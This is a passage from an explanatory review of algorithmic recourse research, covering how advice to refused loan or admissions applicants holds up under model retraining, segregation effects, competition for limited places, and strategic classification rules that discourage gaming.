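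Altmeyer and colleagues want everyone involved to share the external cost, but each of these remedies puts it on the refused person, who has to do more to get the same loan. That may be fair if the extra effort makes her a better risk, as it did for compliant applicants in the last section, but otherwise her effort only keeps the bank's model accurate.

### Why the boundary can move either way

The change goes in this direction because the simulated bank treats everyone who has followed the advice as a good borrower from then on, an assumption Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge. A real bank would eventually see who repaid their loans.

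Suppose a bank accepts applicants who have at least an even chance of repaying. Of 100 past applicants with a certain record, 50 repaid, so that record just qualifies. Another 100 people then reach the same record by following advice. The next model's prediction for that record will depend on how many of these 100 repay.

| The 100 people who followed the advice | Recorded as repaying | Rate the next model learns | New decision for this record |
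|---|---|---|---|
| Count as good cases whatever happens | 100 | 75% | Accepted, and somewhat weaker records too |
| Repay as often as the people already there | 50 | 50% | Accepted, as before |
| Keep the 10% chance they had before | 10 | 30% | Refused |

Altmeyer and colleagues simulated the top row, so their boundary moved outwards. In the middle row, a model flexible enough to learn the rate for every record would not change. A simpler model might, because the new people change which parts of the data it has to fit. In the bottom row, the advice stops working. The bank has learned that people with the recommended record usually default, so it refuses the next applicant who follows the advice. It would also refuse the 50 good borrowers who had that record all along if they reapplied.

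Until the bank retrains, its model accepts nearly everyone who follows such advice. People who act quickly get their loans, but once the bank retrains on their defaults, the same changes no longer get slower applicants accepted.

### When advice survives retraining

The bottom row of the table is the subject of *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. König and colleagues imagine a decision maker who fits the best possible new model to a mixture of old and new data:

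$$P_{\text{mix}}(x, y) = \alpha\, P_{\text{old}}(x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{new}}(x, y)$$

Here $P_{\text{old}}$ describes the original applicants, $P_{\text{new}}$ describes the refused people after they have acted, and $\alpha$ is the share of old data. The cut-off stays the same. Advice is performatively valid for a group of records if, for every value of $\alpha$, the new model accepts every record in the group that the old model accepted. This test is stricter than requiring advice to survive an outside change, such as a recession or a correction to the data, because here the advice itself causes the change.

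A retrained model provably gives an accepted record the same score as before if the people who reached that record by following advice are as likely to be qualified as those who already had it. If one group is more likely to be qualified, the score changes. The test is therefore whether knowing that someone followed advice would help predict their outcome once their new record is known.

König and colleagues found that, if the causal graph has no hidden common causes, such a difference can come from only two sources. Both involve effect features, meaning features that the target influences. The advice may be to change an effect feature, such as the number of commits on GitHub. Or the advice may be to change a cause, such as a degree, but an effect feature helped determine who received the advice or what it was. Advice that avoids both is always performatively valid.

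### The degree that stops counting

Advice to get a degree can fail in the same way as advice to make more commits, though less obviously. König and colleagues show this with an invented population of software engineers, half of whom have a degree. Each has a hidden trait, autonomy, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Among people without a degree, those who are qualified are active on GitHub and the others aren't. Everyone with a degree is active, whether qualified or not.

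The company invites anyone whose record gives at least an even chance of being qualified.

| Record | Share of applicants | Qualified | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, active on GitHub | 50% | 55% | Invited |
| No degree, active on GitHub | 22.5% | 100% | Invited |
| No degree, inactive | 27.5% | 0% | Refused |

Suppose the company advises the refused group to get a degree, and they do. Their GitHub profiles also become active, so their records now look like those of other degree holders, and the current model invites them all. But their autonomy was at most 0.55, since anyone above that would have been qualified without a degree. The degree qualifies only those between 0.45 and 0.55, about 18% of the group (0.10 out of 0.55). Among people who had a degree from the start, 55% are qualified.

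The company retrains with 20% of its data coming from people who followed the advice, so there are 250 new records for every 1,000 old ones. The old records include 500 degree holders, 275 of them qualified, and the new ones add 250 more, about 45 of them qualified. In total, about 320 of the 750 degree holders are qualified. That is 43%, which is below the cut-off, so the new model refuses everyone with a degree. König and colleagues give 48% because they count the new records as a fifth of the degree holders, but they make up a third, since only half of the old applicants have degrees. By the same arithmetic, the model would have refused degree holders even if new data had made up only about 7% of the total.

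The advice helped some of the refused group. None of them was qualified before, and nearly one in five was afterwards. But the retrained model refuses all of them, and it also refuses the original degree holders, more than half of whom are qualified, because they hold the same degree as the newcomers.

The company could limit the harm by recording who had reapplied. It would then see that a degree is a better sign of qualification in one group than in the other, and go on inviting the original holders. This wouldn't help the people who took the advice, since only 18% of them are qualified. They needed better advice at the start. The individual version of improvement-focused recourse would have calculated that 18% chance beforehand and would not have recommended the degree at any required confidence above it. The subgroup version compares them with everybody, gives the degree a 55% chance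 of success, and would have recommended it to anyone who asked for a 50% chance.

Another solution is to stop using GitHub activity, which would remove the temptation to game it. A model that used only the degree would refuse everyone without one, including those already qualified. If everyone it refused then got a degree, 55% of them would be qualified, the same rate as among the original holders, and retraining would change nothing. But the company's accuracy would fall from 77.5% to 55%, and it would have sent 225 people in every 1,000 back to university for a degree they didn't need.

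### Two assumptions that protect advice about causes

König and colleagues identify two situations in which advice to change only the causes of an outcome is certain to remain valid after the model is retrained, even if features that are effects of the outcome helped determine the advice.

One protection is that the hidden influences, those missing from the records, change independently between applications. For example, a patient in a closed psychiatric unit asks to spend a day outside, and staff decide using a general risk score and a short interview that reflects the patient's mood that day. If the hidden influences are things like the weather and the choice of interview questions, yesterday's refusal gives no information about today's decision. Engineers with low autonomy will still have low autonomy after a degree, so this protection doesn't apply to them. As with Plečko and colleagues'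 student who resits an exam, the answer depends on how much the hidden influences persist between attempts.

The other protection applies when the hidden influences stay the same and the new record reveals as much about them as the old one did. This is the case if they add to or multiply the effects of the recorded features. The degree example doesn't meet this condition, because GitHub activity shows who is autonomous only among people without a degree. A degree makes everyone active, which erases the information that led the company to refuse them. If activity still tracked qualification among degree holders, people who had taken the degree without becoming qualified would be inactive, and any model could tell them apart. The advice would then be performatively valid, but only 18% of those who followed it would get an interview, from the old model or the new one. Performative validity ensures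 that retraining doesn't make things worse for people with accepted records, but not that following the advice leads to an accepted record.

### Advice to change an effect

Neither assumption protects advice to change an effect feature, as the psychiatric unit shows. Suppose the general score and the interview result both average zero across patients, with higher numbers meaning safer. A patient's real safety on a given day is the general score plus a random influence, and the interview result is that safety plus another random influence. If the general score and both random influences follow bell curves of the same width, the best rule is to let patients out when the general score and interview result add up to zero or more.

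A patient with a general score of −1 needs an interview result of +1 to be let out. Half the patients with that general score who reach +1 honestly are safe to go out. If she has instead learned which answers to give, her interview result is no evidence of whether she is safe, and her chance of being safe is 16%, the same as for anyone with a general score of −1. Once some patients have been coached, fewer than half of those with this record are safe, so the retrained model keeps them all in, including those who answered honestly. The same happens to everyone on the boundary with a general score below zero. The staff end up relying more on the general score, which patients can't change by learning what to say.

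This happens readily because people who change only an effect, whom Fokkema and colleagues call defiant, remain less likely to be qualified than the cut-off requires if the hidden influences stay the same. They therefore lower the success rate among everyone with their new record. The number of newcomers needed to bring that rate below the cut-off depends on how far past the boundary they move. On the boundary, the success rate equals the cut-off, so even a few are enough. At a record where 70% of people succeed, newcomers with a 10% chance would have to make up more than a third of the group before the rate fell below one half. Robust advice with a wide margin can therefore delay the failure, but it can't prevent it if enough people follow the advice.

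### How far acceptance falls

König and colleagues tested minimal-change explanations, causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse on five simulated populations and one based on real college records. In each, the model used one cause and one effect of the target. The researchers generated advice for 5,000 refused people in each simulated population and 1,000 in the college one, and repeated the experiment ten times. They used the causal equations to calculate what would happen to each person who acted, then retrained the model on data in which these people made up one third. The hidden influences stayed the same throughout.

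The table shows the percentage-point change, from before to after retraining, in the share of advised people the model accepts. The simulated populations differ in how the features and hidden influences combine.

| Population | Minimal change | Causal, individual | Causal, subgroup | Improvement-focused, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line effects, hidden influences added | −94 | −93 | −90 | 0 |
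| Straight-line effects, hidden influences multiplied | −85 | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Curved effects, hidden influences added | −88 | −87 | −87 | 0 |
| Curved effects, hidden influences multiplied | −1 | −16 | −1 | 0 |
| Features and hidden influences added, then cubed | −98 | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −81 | −79 | 0 |

In the college case, the model predicts whether a student's first-year grades will be above the median. After retraining, the acceptance rate of people who had followed minimal-change or causal advice was about 80 percentage points lower. The rate for those who had followed improvement-focused advice stayed the same, in this and every other population. Acceptance fell far less in the 2022 experiments, where refitted models still accepted most people who had gamed the model. The 2022 models were not trained on anyone who had followed the advice, whereas these were trained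 on thousands of such people.

In the fourth population, however, acceptance hardly changed for two of the three methods that aimed at it. People who followed that advice were still, on average, 16 points less likely to be qualified than others with the same record, but this seldom changed the decision. So advice to change an effect always damages the relation between record and target, but doesn't always lead to refusals.

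Improvement-focused advice almost never changed that relation. In the cubed population, the individual version did change it, but for the better. People who had followed the advice were on average 21 points more likely to be qualified than others with the same record. The failure in the degree example is possible, but it didn't arise in any of the tests. This is somewhat reassuring, because three of the five simulated populations fall outside the conditions that the theorems cover.

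The researchers set the costs so that changing the effect was always more attractive, which meant that the minimal-change and causal methods always recommended it. The results show how much damage such advice does, but they are little evidence of how often real advice would be of this kind. The improvement-focused method also had the true causal equations, which no university has. König and colleagues computed the students' responses from linear equations, which they fitted to the college records using a causal graph from earlier work. In that graph, first-year grades influence one of the features, although an admissions office sees the features before those grades exist. The graph makes more sense if the target represents the ability behind the grades.

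They also retrained only once, leaving open whether different kinds of advice stabilize over many rounds. Perdomo and colleagues' theory suggests that if followers are as likely to succeed as others with the same record, the best possible model is already stable. If the advice relies on gaming, each new model will give less weight to the gamed feature, and the advice will shift to whatever feature is now easiest to change. An institution that kept giving such advice and retraining would lose a useful feature each time.

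König and colleagues conclude that whoever runs a model should recommend only actions that can improve a person's qualification, and should not rely on standard minimal-change or causal advice. Their results strongly support this when the advice targets effects of being qualified and many people follow it. If few people act, or the bank rarely retrains the model, a person who games it may well be approved before it changes.

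### When advice sorts people into groups

Advice can change a population in ways that accuracy and acceptance rates don't measure. Gao and Lakkaraju (2023), in *On the Impact of Algorithmic Recourse on Social Segregation*, asked whether such advice makes social groups less alike. In their example, a lender tells men to raise their credit scores and women to get more education, because those are the smallest changes for each. If everyone complies, the men who get loans will have high credit scores and the women will be highly educated. In effect, the lender applies a different standard to each group. A recession that makes credit scores hard to raise would then shut out men in particular.

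Gao and Lakkaraju began with an invented population of men and women whose records partly overlap, and a model that predicts repayment perfectly. They measured segregation as the average distance between records of men and women, minus the average distance between records within a group. From a starting value of 2.90, it rose to 3.23 when everyone the model refused made the smallest change, and to 3.42 when the advice instead directed people to realistic profiles. The second kind of advice takes into account features that people can't change, including sex, so it directs men to the profiles of successful men and women to those of successful women. Gao and Lakkaraju proved that for populations of this shape, both kinds of advice always increase segregation.

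Their alternative, balanced recourse, recommends only records that are common among successful people of both groups. In the invented population, it lowered the index to 2.35. They then tested it on public data about loans, law students and reoffending, using measures that sociologists developed to study segregated neighbourhoods. Applying three measures to each of the two lending datasets gave six comparisons. Each of the four existing methods made segregation worse in two to four of these, while neither version of balanced recourse made it worse in any.

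The size of the effect varied a lot. On the German credit data, an index of how unevenly men and women are spread over types of record (where zero is perfectly even) rose from 0.179 to 0.197 with Wachter and colleagues' method and to 0.234 with one of the realistic methods. The balanced versions lowered it to 0.173 and 0.104. On the Give Me Some Credit data, the same index, calculated for age groups, stayed between 0.119 and 0.126 with every method. On the German data, the balanced versions also required changes more than twice as large as Wachter and colleagues' method did, and one of them often found no change that worked.

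Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019), in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, had earlier studied the same question for people who respond to a model by imitating successful people around them rather than by following advice. Gao and Lakkaraju draw on that work to acknowledge that segregation isn't always unfair, since groups may choose to specialise in different qualifications. But people don't choose a specialism when an algorithm assigns it to them because it takes the smallest change to reach. Gao and Lakkaraju assumed that everyone follows the advice, which they regard as the worst case, and they didn't retrain the model afterwards. A lender that did retrain its model would be using data from men and women who reached approval by different routes, and its next round of advice would start from those differences.

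## What happens when places are limited?

When an institution can accept only a fixed number of people, its advice on how to get accepted can fail even if the scoring model stays the same. If a university admits its highest-scoring applicants, for example, the cut-off depends on who applies and how they score. Applicants who raise their scores by following the university's advice can therefore raise the cut-off for everyone else.

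### Ten applicants and four places

Suppose ten people apply for four university places. Four score 80, 72, 66 and 61, and the rest score below 60, so the university sets its cut-off at 60. The next year the same ten compete again, and the university draws lots to break ties. The table shows what happens if the six rejected applicants all aim for the same score.

| What the six refused people do | Places they win | Original four who keep their places |
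|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4 |
| All reach 60, the old cut-off | 0 | 4 |
| All reach 70 | 2 | 2 |
| All reach 81 | 4 | 0 |

Reaching the old cut-off gains them nothing because the same four people are still above it. If only two of the six act on a target of 70, both get in, but if all six do, they compete for the same two places.

The last row is the best the six can do as a group. If an institution accepts a share $a$ of applicants, it refuses $1-a$, and the share of refused people who can succeed next time is at most

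$$\min\left(1, \frac{a}{1-a}\right).$$

The limit is two thirds when $a$ is 0.4 and one ninth when $a$ is 0.1. There is no limit when $a$ is one half or more. Better advice can't raise the limit, because each place that a refused person gains is one that somebody else doesn't get.

Lenders face a similar problem if they have a fixed amount to lend. In *Robust Recourse for Binary Allocation Problems*, Segal, George and colleagues treat lending as a knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a limited space. Whether a person gets a loan then depends on the budget and the other applicants as well as her own record.

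### Applying again and again

Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated people who keep reapplying. Each run started with 100 people and lasted 50 rounds. In every round, the ten people with the highest scores got a place and left, eight to twelve newcomers arrived, and everyone refused was told how to reach that round's cut-off. They measured the advice's reliability as the share of people who got a place among those who had reached the previous cut-off and so expected one.

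The cut-off stays the same only if the number of people who beat the old one, newcomers included, equals the number of places, which rarely happened. When people who acted did exactly what the advice said, reliability always tended to fall. It was close to zero when at least about half of the refused people acted in each round and at least nine newcomers arrived. The cut-off hardly moved in these runs, presumably because so many people had scores exactly on it. An institution that watched only its cut-off would therefore have missed the fall in reliability.

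In other runs, people could do more or less than the advice said. When there were fewer newcomers than places, the pool shrank and the cut-off fell, so the advice was reliable but people had worked harder than they needed to. Advice that was easier to follow tended to be less reliable, because more people followed it. Making advice easier is therefore sensible for one applicant, but it can make the advice less reliable when many compete for the same places.

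Fonseca and colleagues suggest telling people their estimated chance of success if they make the changes by a certain date. An institution could estimate this from how many newcomers apply, how many people reapply and how much they improve. But the behaviour in the simulation is guesswork. Bell, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2024), in *The Game Of Recourse*, turned the simulation into an interactive tool partly because they knew of no public data on how people respond to such advice.

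### People who start further behind

Competition is harder on people who start with lower scores. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*, Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) simulated two groups competing for 100 places a round. The best applicants in each group were equally strong, and the groups had nearly equal acceptance rates, so the selection was fair by a common standard. But the weaker applicants in the disadvantaged group started up to three standard deviations behind their counterparts in the other group.

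The table shows results over 20 rounds for that largest gap. It compares ordinary selection with a remedy that divides the places between the groups according to their size and picks the highest scorers within each. Effort is the total change in a successful person's record, and a ratio of 1 means both groups needed the same amount.

| How hard people try | Effort ratio, ordinary selection | Effort ratio, places shared by group | Extra rounds, ordinary selection | Extra rounds, places shared by group |
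|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups equally | 1.64 | 1.21 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Advantaged group twice as hard | 1.43 | 0.98 | 2.53 | −0.03 |
| Disadvantaged group twice as hard | 1.61 | 1.67 | −0.17 | −0.05 |

The disadvantaged group got in about as quickly as the others by trying twice as hard, but each success took 61% more effort. Dividing the places between the groups nearly removed the difference in waiting time in every case, but it didn't reduce the difference in effort when the disadvantaged group was already trying harder. It can also mean accepting some people with lower scores than others who are refused, and Bell and colleagues did not measure any resulting loss to the institution.

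*Equalizing Recourse across Groups* (2019) proposes changing the model instead, so that refused people in each group have equal recourse. When Bell and colleagues applied this method over repeated rounds, the decision boundary in one experiment gradually turned round until the model gave people an incentive to make their records worse.

### Advice that stays good for several rounds

If the old cut-off is too low a target, the institution has to predict a higher one. Ceccon and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. They wanted advice to stay valid for a set number of rounds, so that, for example, someone refused a PhD place would have time to take a master's degree.

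They trained two programs. One learned the easiest changes that lead to a given score by observing which changes simulated people managed to make. The other set the target score in each round based on who was applying. It was rewarded for advice that was both reliable and feasible, with feasibility measured as the share of recently refused people who reapplied after following the advice in full. If only reliability counted, the program could do well by setting targets that hardly anyone could reach. The simulated people sometimes failed to make a change, waited before reapplying, or gave up after several refusals.

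With nine places and ten newcomers a round, advice to reach the latest cut-off was only about 40% reliable with two of the three standard methods tested. The table shows the feasibility of three other approaches, each adjusted to be about 95% reliable.

| How the advice is chosen | Feasibility when valid for one round | Feasibility when valid for five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Learned target, learned changes | 71% | 45% |
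| Learned target, smallest change | 63% | 42% |
| Latest cut-off plus a fixed margin | 57% | 36% |

Keeping the advice valid for longer required a higher target, so fewer people could reach it. With all changes made harder, even the best approach had a feasibility of only 30% for one round. The learned target beat the fixed margin partly because it could go down. In one run the cut-off was 0.63, the program set the target at 0.60, and everyone who aimed for it got in.

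In a test with applicants modelled on German credit records, the method raised reliability from 43% to 89%, but feasibility fell from 78% to 40%. Multiplying reliability by feasibility gives the approximate share of refused people who followed the advice and got in, which rose only from 34% to 36%. The main benefit was that fewer people did everything the advice asked and were refused again, about 4% instead of 44%. Neither reliability nor feasibility reflects the effort of people who tried for the higher target and fell short.

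### Sending people to different lenders or different targets

Some crowding happens only because everyone receives the same kind of advice. Suppose Priya could qualify at bank A with one unit of effort or at bank B with two, while Tom would need one unit for A or five for B. Bank A has money for one more loan. If both are advised to make the smallest change, both will apply to A and one will be turned down. If Priya applies to B instead, both get loans with three units of effort in total.

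Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, solve this matching problem for any number of people and lenders, and calculate how best to divide a fixed number of places among the lenders. If there are at least as many places as people, everyone can have their easiest option, provided the places are at the right lenders. The method needs a central planner who knows how much effort each person would need for each lender, and it assumes that lenders have no preference among applicants. Competing banks have little reason to cooperate in this way.

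Ehyaei, Shirali and Samadi (2024), in *Collective Counterfactual Explanations via Optimal Transport*, compare ordinary advice to a navigation app that sends every driver down the same quick road. Their method spreads people over a region beyond the decision boundary so that they are distributed like the people already there, while keeping the total effort the changes require as low as possible. This prevents crowding at the boundary but doesn't create more places. If an institution still takes the highest scorers, the people the method sends to the lower end of the region will lose out to those it sends further.

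### Choosing whom to advise and how high to aim

In the ten-applicant example, advising two people to reach 70 gets as many refused people accepted as advising all six, with far less effort. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) turns this into a general method that chooses who receives advice and what score each should aim for.

The scoring model stays fixed and the institution accepts a fixed share of applicants. Each refused person has the same budget, which is the largest change they can make, and only people who could reach the old cut-off within it are eligible for advice. Everyone who gets advice follows it exactly. The institution then recalculates the cut-off for the whole population, including those it accepted the first time. The method looks for the policy that minimises

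$$C - \lambda V,$$

where $C$ is the average change that refused people make, counting those who receive no advice, and $V$ is the share of refused people who get in. The number $\lambda$ sets how much an acceptance is worth relative to effort.

The calculation is difficult because each person's advice affects the cut-off for everyone else. Jabbari's algorithm replaces the sharp yes or no at the cut-off with a smooth curve, so it can calculate how far the cut-off would move if the advice changed slightly and improve the advice in small steps.

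Jabbari tested the method on four public datasets and two artificial populations, usually with 40% of applicants accepted and a budget of 0.75. Advising every eligible person to reach the old cut-off took effort on their part but got barely more of them accepted than giving no advice. A higher target shared by everyone who could reach it often gave the best return on effort when success rates were low or moderate. Personal targets led to the highest success rates but required larger changes. On records of Californian incomes, the median change was 0.73 with personal targets and selection, close to the 0.75 budget, and 0.59 with a common target.

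A larger budget lets people reach targets that win places. In one test on the income records, raising the budget from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the share of refused people who got in from 9.6% to 51.4%, and their average change rose from 0.05 to 1.11. At the larger budget, a common target worked about as well with an average change of 0.61, so more than 40% of the effort under personal targets was unnecessary.

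Out of 1,000 applicants, the institution accepts 400 and refuses 600. If 51.4% of those refused, about 308 people, get in on the second round, about 308 of the original 400 lose their places. Jabbari acknowledges that people accepted at first may lose out. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on whether the newcomers have improved, and the method assumes that anyone who changes their record becomes as qualified as others with that record. If they have only gamed the model, the institution has replaced most of its original choices with people who are no better qualified than when it refused them.

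Giving advice only to the people the method selected saved a lot of effort. On one artificial population, advising everyone eligible instead raised the average change by half, from 0.148 to 0.223, but the share of refused people who got in rose only from 13.9% to 14.4%. Partial take-up had a similar effect on the German credit data. When half of the people who received advice followed it, the effort was halved and 20.9% of refused people got in, compared with 31.2% when everyone followed it.

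But on US census income data, the method advised 83.9% of eligible men and 66.7% of eligible women. Among people who had been refused, advice raised the share who got in by about 23 percentage points for men and about 11 for women. Everyone eligible could have reached the old cut-off, so differences in eligibility can't explain the gap in who received advice, though they may explain part of the gap in acceptances. The method is designed only to produce a good total, and features that people can't change still influence whom it selects.

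### May an institution advise only some of the people it refuses?

When places are limited, advising everyone may leave the refused people themselves worse off. This differs from the concern that advice harms the institution, which might hold it back, for instance, because advice also helps people cheat, as *Transparency Through the Lens of Recourse and Manipulation* argues.

Boxer and Neill, in *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles*, want advice to lead reliably to acceptance, to be realistic for a large share of people, and to be fair. The first two aims conflict when places are limited. If an institution accepts 40% of applicants and wants its advice to work for 95% of those who carry it out, at most about 70% of refused people can carry it out. If it accepts 10%, at most about 12% can. A highly selective university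 therefore can't give most of the people it turns away advice that is both reliable and realistic.

*Equalizing Recourse across Groups* objects to giving one group token recourse while covertly discriminating, though it doesn't claim that recourse must be available to everyone. Jabbari's results show that a gap between groups can arise without an intention to discriminate. An institution that chooses whom to advise should therefore compare the groups before it sends any letters.

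The institution should also doubt its estimate of what people can do. The method gives everyone the same budget, but a real applicant may have more time or money than the institution assumes. Telling all refused people their chances, as Fonseca and colleagues suggest, lets them decide for themselves. But the estimate of those chances has to allow for how many people will act on it, or it will mislead them as the old cut-off did.

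When people are equally placed, the university in the example could also hold a draw. If it picks two of the six at random and advises them to reach 70, each of the six has a one-in-three chance of a place. They would have the same chance if all six did the work, but the draw spares four of them the effort. The plan fails if the other four hear about the target and aim for it too, unless the university reserves places for the two it picked. If the work is worth doing anyway, such as learning more mathematics, the four who lose the draw may miss something that would have helped them elsewhere.

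## Can a decision rule be built so that gaming does not pay?

Most of the methods so far change the advice and leave the institution's model alone, but the institution can also change the model. If applicants hide their debts by moving them to relatives, a bank could give debt less weight, raise its cut-off, or rely on facts that are harder to fake. Strategic classification is the study of which decision rule works best when people will change their features in response to it.

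### A game in which the institution moves first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or refusing records. Contestant sees the rule and may alter his record, at a cost that both players know. Acceptance is worth +1 to him and refusal −1, so he alters a refused record if he can get it accepted at a cost below 2. Jury wants its decisions to match what the original records deserved, so no change can improve Contestant's case and every change he makes is gaming.

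Their opening example is the number of books in a child's home, which is correlated with success at school. If a school used that number for admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads. Suppose that children from homes with at least 50 books do well, that a book costs £10, and that every family would spend up to £1,000 to get a place. With a cut-off of 50 books, every family gets in, because even a family with no books needs to spend only £500. With a cut-off of 150, families who started with at least 50 books can afford the difference and the others can't. The school then admits exactly the children that a cut-off of 50 would have admitted if nobody had bought books.

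Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate a nearly optimal rule when each record has a price and moving between records costs the difference in price, as with the books. People who want to be accepted go to the cheapest record that the rule accepts, so only the price of that record matters. Jury can therefore replace any rule with a cut-off on price and lose nothing, so it has only one number to learn from past cases, the cut-off. The resulting rule weighs features by what they cost to acquire, so it ignores any feature that costs nothing to fake, even one that predicts well.

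The researchers tested the method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can get past a filter by deleting a link, but then loses the revenue the link would have earned, and they based their cost estimates on losses of this kind. Their rule was more accurate than a standard classifier even when the estimates were quite inaccurate and the spammers gamed only a little.

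Hardt and colleagues proved that with other kinds of cost, getting close to the best rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method would finish in reasonable time on large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore considers a Jury that looks for small changes that improve its current rule and stops when it finds none.

The game also assumes that the institution publishes a rule and keeps it while people respond. A bank that refits its model faster than applicants can adapt breaks this assumption. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that the process then settles where it would if applicants had chosen their behaviour first and the bank had responded.

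### What qualified people pay

The school with the cut-off of 150 makes no mistakes, but families with between 50 and 149 books have to buy up to 100 more to get places that their children deserved from the start. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost of this kind the social burden of a rule $f$:

$$B(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\, f(x') = \text{yes}} c(x, x') \ \Big|\ Y = 1\Big]$$

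Here $c(x, x')$ is the cost of moving from record $x$ to record $x'$, and $Y = 1$ restricts the average to people who are qualified.

If nobody responded to the rule, the most accurate rule would accept everyone with at least an even chance of being qualified. When people do respond, a higher cut-off is more accurate, up to a point. Milli and colleagues proved that every gain in accuracy over the even-chance rule adds to the burden, and that the most accurate rule imposes a greater burden than any less strict rule. They usually recommend a cut-off between the two. A university makes this compromise when it drops an entrance test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars and adds little to its predictions.

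The burden also falls unequally. Suppose some families find every pound twice as hard to spare and would spend only £500 on a place. Those with between 50 and 99 books are qualified, but they can't reach 150, so the school now refuses them. More generally, if every change is $\kappa$ times as hard for one group as for another, and the qualified people in both groups have the same records, the burden on the first group is $\kappa$ times as large. The gap between the groups therefore widens whenever the cut-off rises.

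Raising a cut-off can widen the gap in burden between two groups even if improving a score is equally hard for both. Milli and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, where lenders typically require 58 for their best rates. Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so raising the cut-off added more to the burden on Black borrowers. This held whatever the researchers assumed about how hard it was to gain a point, which they did not measure.

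The proof that accuracy and burden rise together assumes that a record with a higher chance of success is always harder to reach. König and colleagues' hospital example violates this assumption. An infected, unvaccinated visitor who takes cough drops gets a record that belongs to someone without Covid 65% of the time. Getting vaccinated is five times as hard for her, and if her symptoms remain, it gives her a record that belongs to someone without Covid 35% of the time. The trade-off may still hold in such a case, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

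### Disclosed rules in a Kenyan experiment

An institution that knows which features are easy to fake can give them less weight instead of demanding more of everybody. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tried this with 1,557 people in Kenya. Lenders there and elsewhere use records of how people use their phones to decide on small loans, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their limits. The researchers built an app that collected similar data and paid users according to that data.

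They first used the app to check that ordinary phone use predicted things such as income and intelligence test scores. To measure how hard each habit was to change, they then offered randomly chosen participants money to change particular habits, such as making more calls in a week or receiving fewer texts. People found it easier to change the calls and texts they sent than those they received, and easier to change texts than calls. They also found it easier to change simple measures, such as average call length, than complicated ones, such as the variation in call length.

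These estimates went into the choice of rule. An ordinary linear rule picks the weights $\beta$ that fit people's past behaviour $x_i$ best. The researchers' rule instead minimises

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - \beta \cdot x_i(\beta)\big)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the right decision for person $i$ and $x_i(\beta)$ is how that person would behave if the weights were $\beta$. The rule fits past data less well because it is meant to fit the data it will cause.

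In the last stage, the researchers offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (roughly 10 US dollars) if the app classified them as, for example, a high earner. They varied how much people learned about the rule. Disclosing the rules reduced the predictive performance of the standard ones by 23% on average, and of those designed to account for gaming by about 8%.

This is much better evidence than a simulation, because real people were trying to fool a real rule for money. It also weakens the case for secrecy, since Björkegren and colleagues show that an institution can estimate what it would lose by disclosing its rule before it does so. But people would presumably try harder for a loan than for 10 dollars, so a lender would have to measure again how hard each habit is to change at those stakes. The lender would also learn from borrowers' repayments, which takes longer than checking survey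 answers.

The experiment treated all responses as gaming, which was reasonable because sending more texts doesn't raise anyone's income. Other responses are harder to classify. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which one of the top five reasons for saving money in digital accounts was to qualify for a larger loan. Those people may have saved to please a lender, but they still had savings afterwards.

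### Rules that make people better

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) compared the average target before and after people respond to a decision rule. They classed a rule as encouraging improvement if the average rises, and gaming otherwise. They proved that reliably designing rules that encourage improvement requires working out which features cause which.

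The proof shows that a method that could always find a rule that makes people better could also be used to find causes. Suppose a lender's records show that salary and savings rise together, and nobody knows which influences the other. If the method finds a rule that raises savings among people who can change only their salary, then salary influences savings. If there is no such rule, savings must influence salary. Repeating this for every linked pair of features gives the whole causal graph. Records alone generally can't show which feature influences the other, so no method that uses only records can always find a rule that makes people better.

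The burden theorem assumes that costs always rise with a person's real chance of success. Miller and colleagues showed that anyone who can write down such costs already knows which features are causes.

A decision rule can encourage improvement even if it uses no causes. In one of their examples, a cause $X$ produces the target $Y$, which produces an effect $Z$, and the rule rewards only $Z$. Suppose these are study, skill and code commits. If studying makes commits easier to write, getting more of them with the least effort involves some study. Under one set of assumptions about effort, an applicant responds to the rule by adding 1.25 units of commits and 0.5 units of study, and her skill rises by 0.5. If study doesn't make commits easier, as when a tool writes them, she adds only commits and her skill stays the same. Whether a rule encourages gaming therefore depends on what people find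 easiest as well as on which features it uses.

### Making useful effort the best investment

Kleinberg and Raghavan's *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) uses a school course to show how much a decision rule's weights alone can discourage gaming. A teacher grades a test and some homework. Students can study, which raises both scores, or they can cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Cheating is then the faster way to raise the test score, and copying is the faster way to raise the homework score.

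If each piece counts for half the grade, though, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of either kind of cheating adds 1.5, so the best plan is to study all the time. If the test counts for 80%, cheating on it adds 2.4 points an hour, which is more than studying adds. With these numbers, the teacher gets students to study as long as neither piece counts for more than two thirds of the grade.

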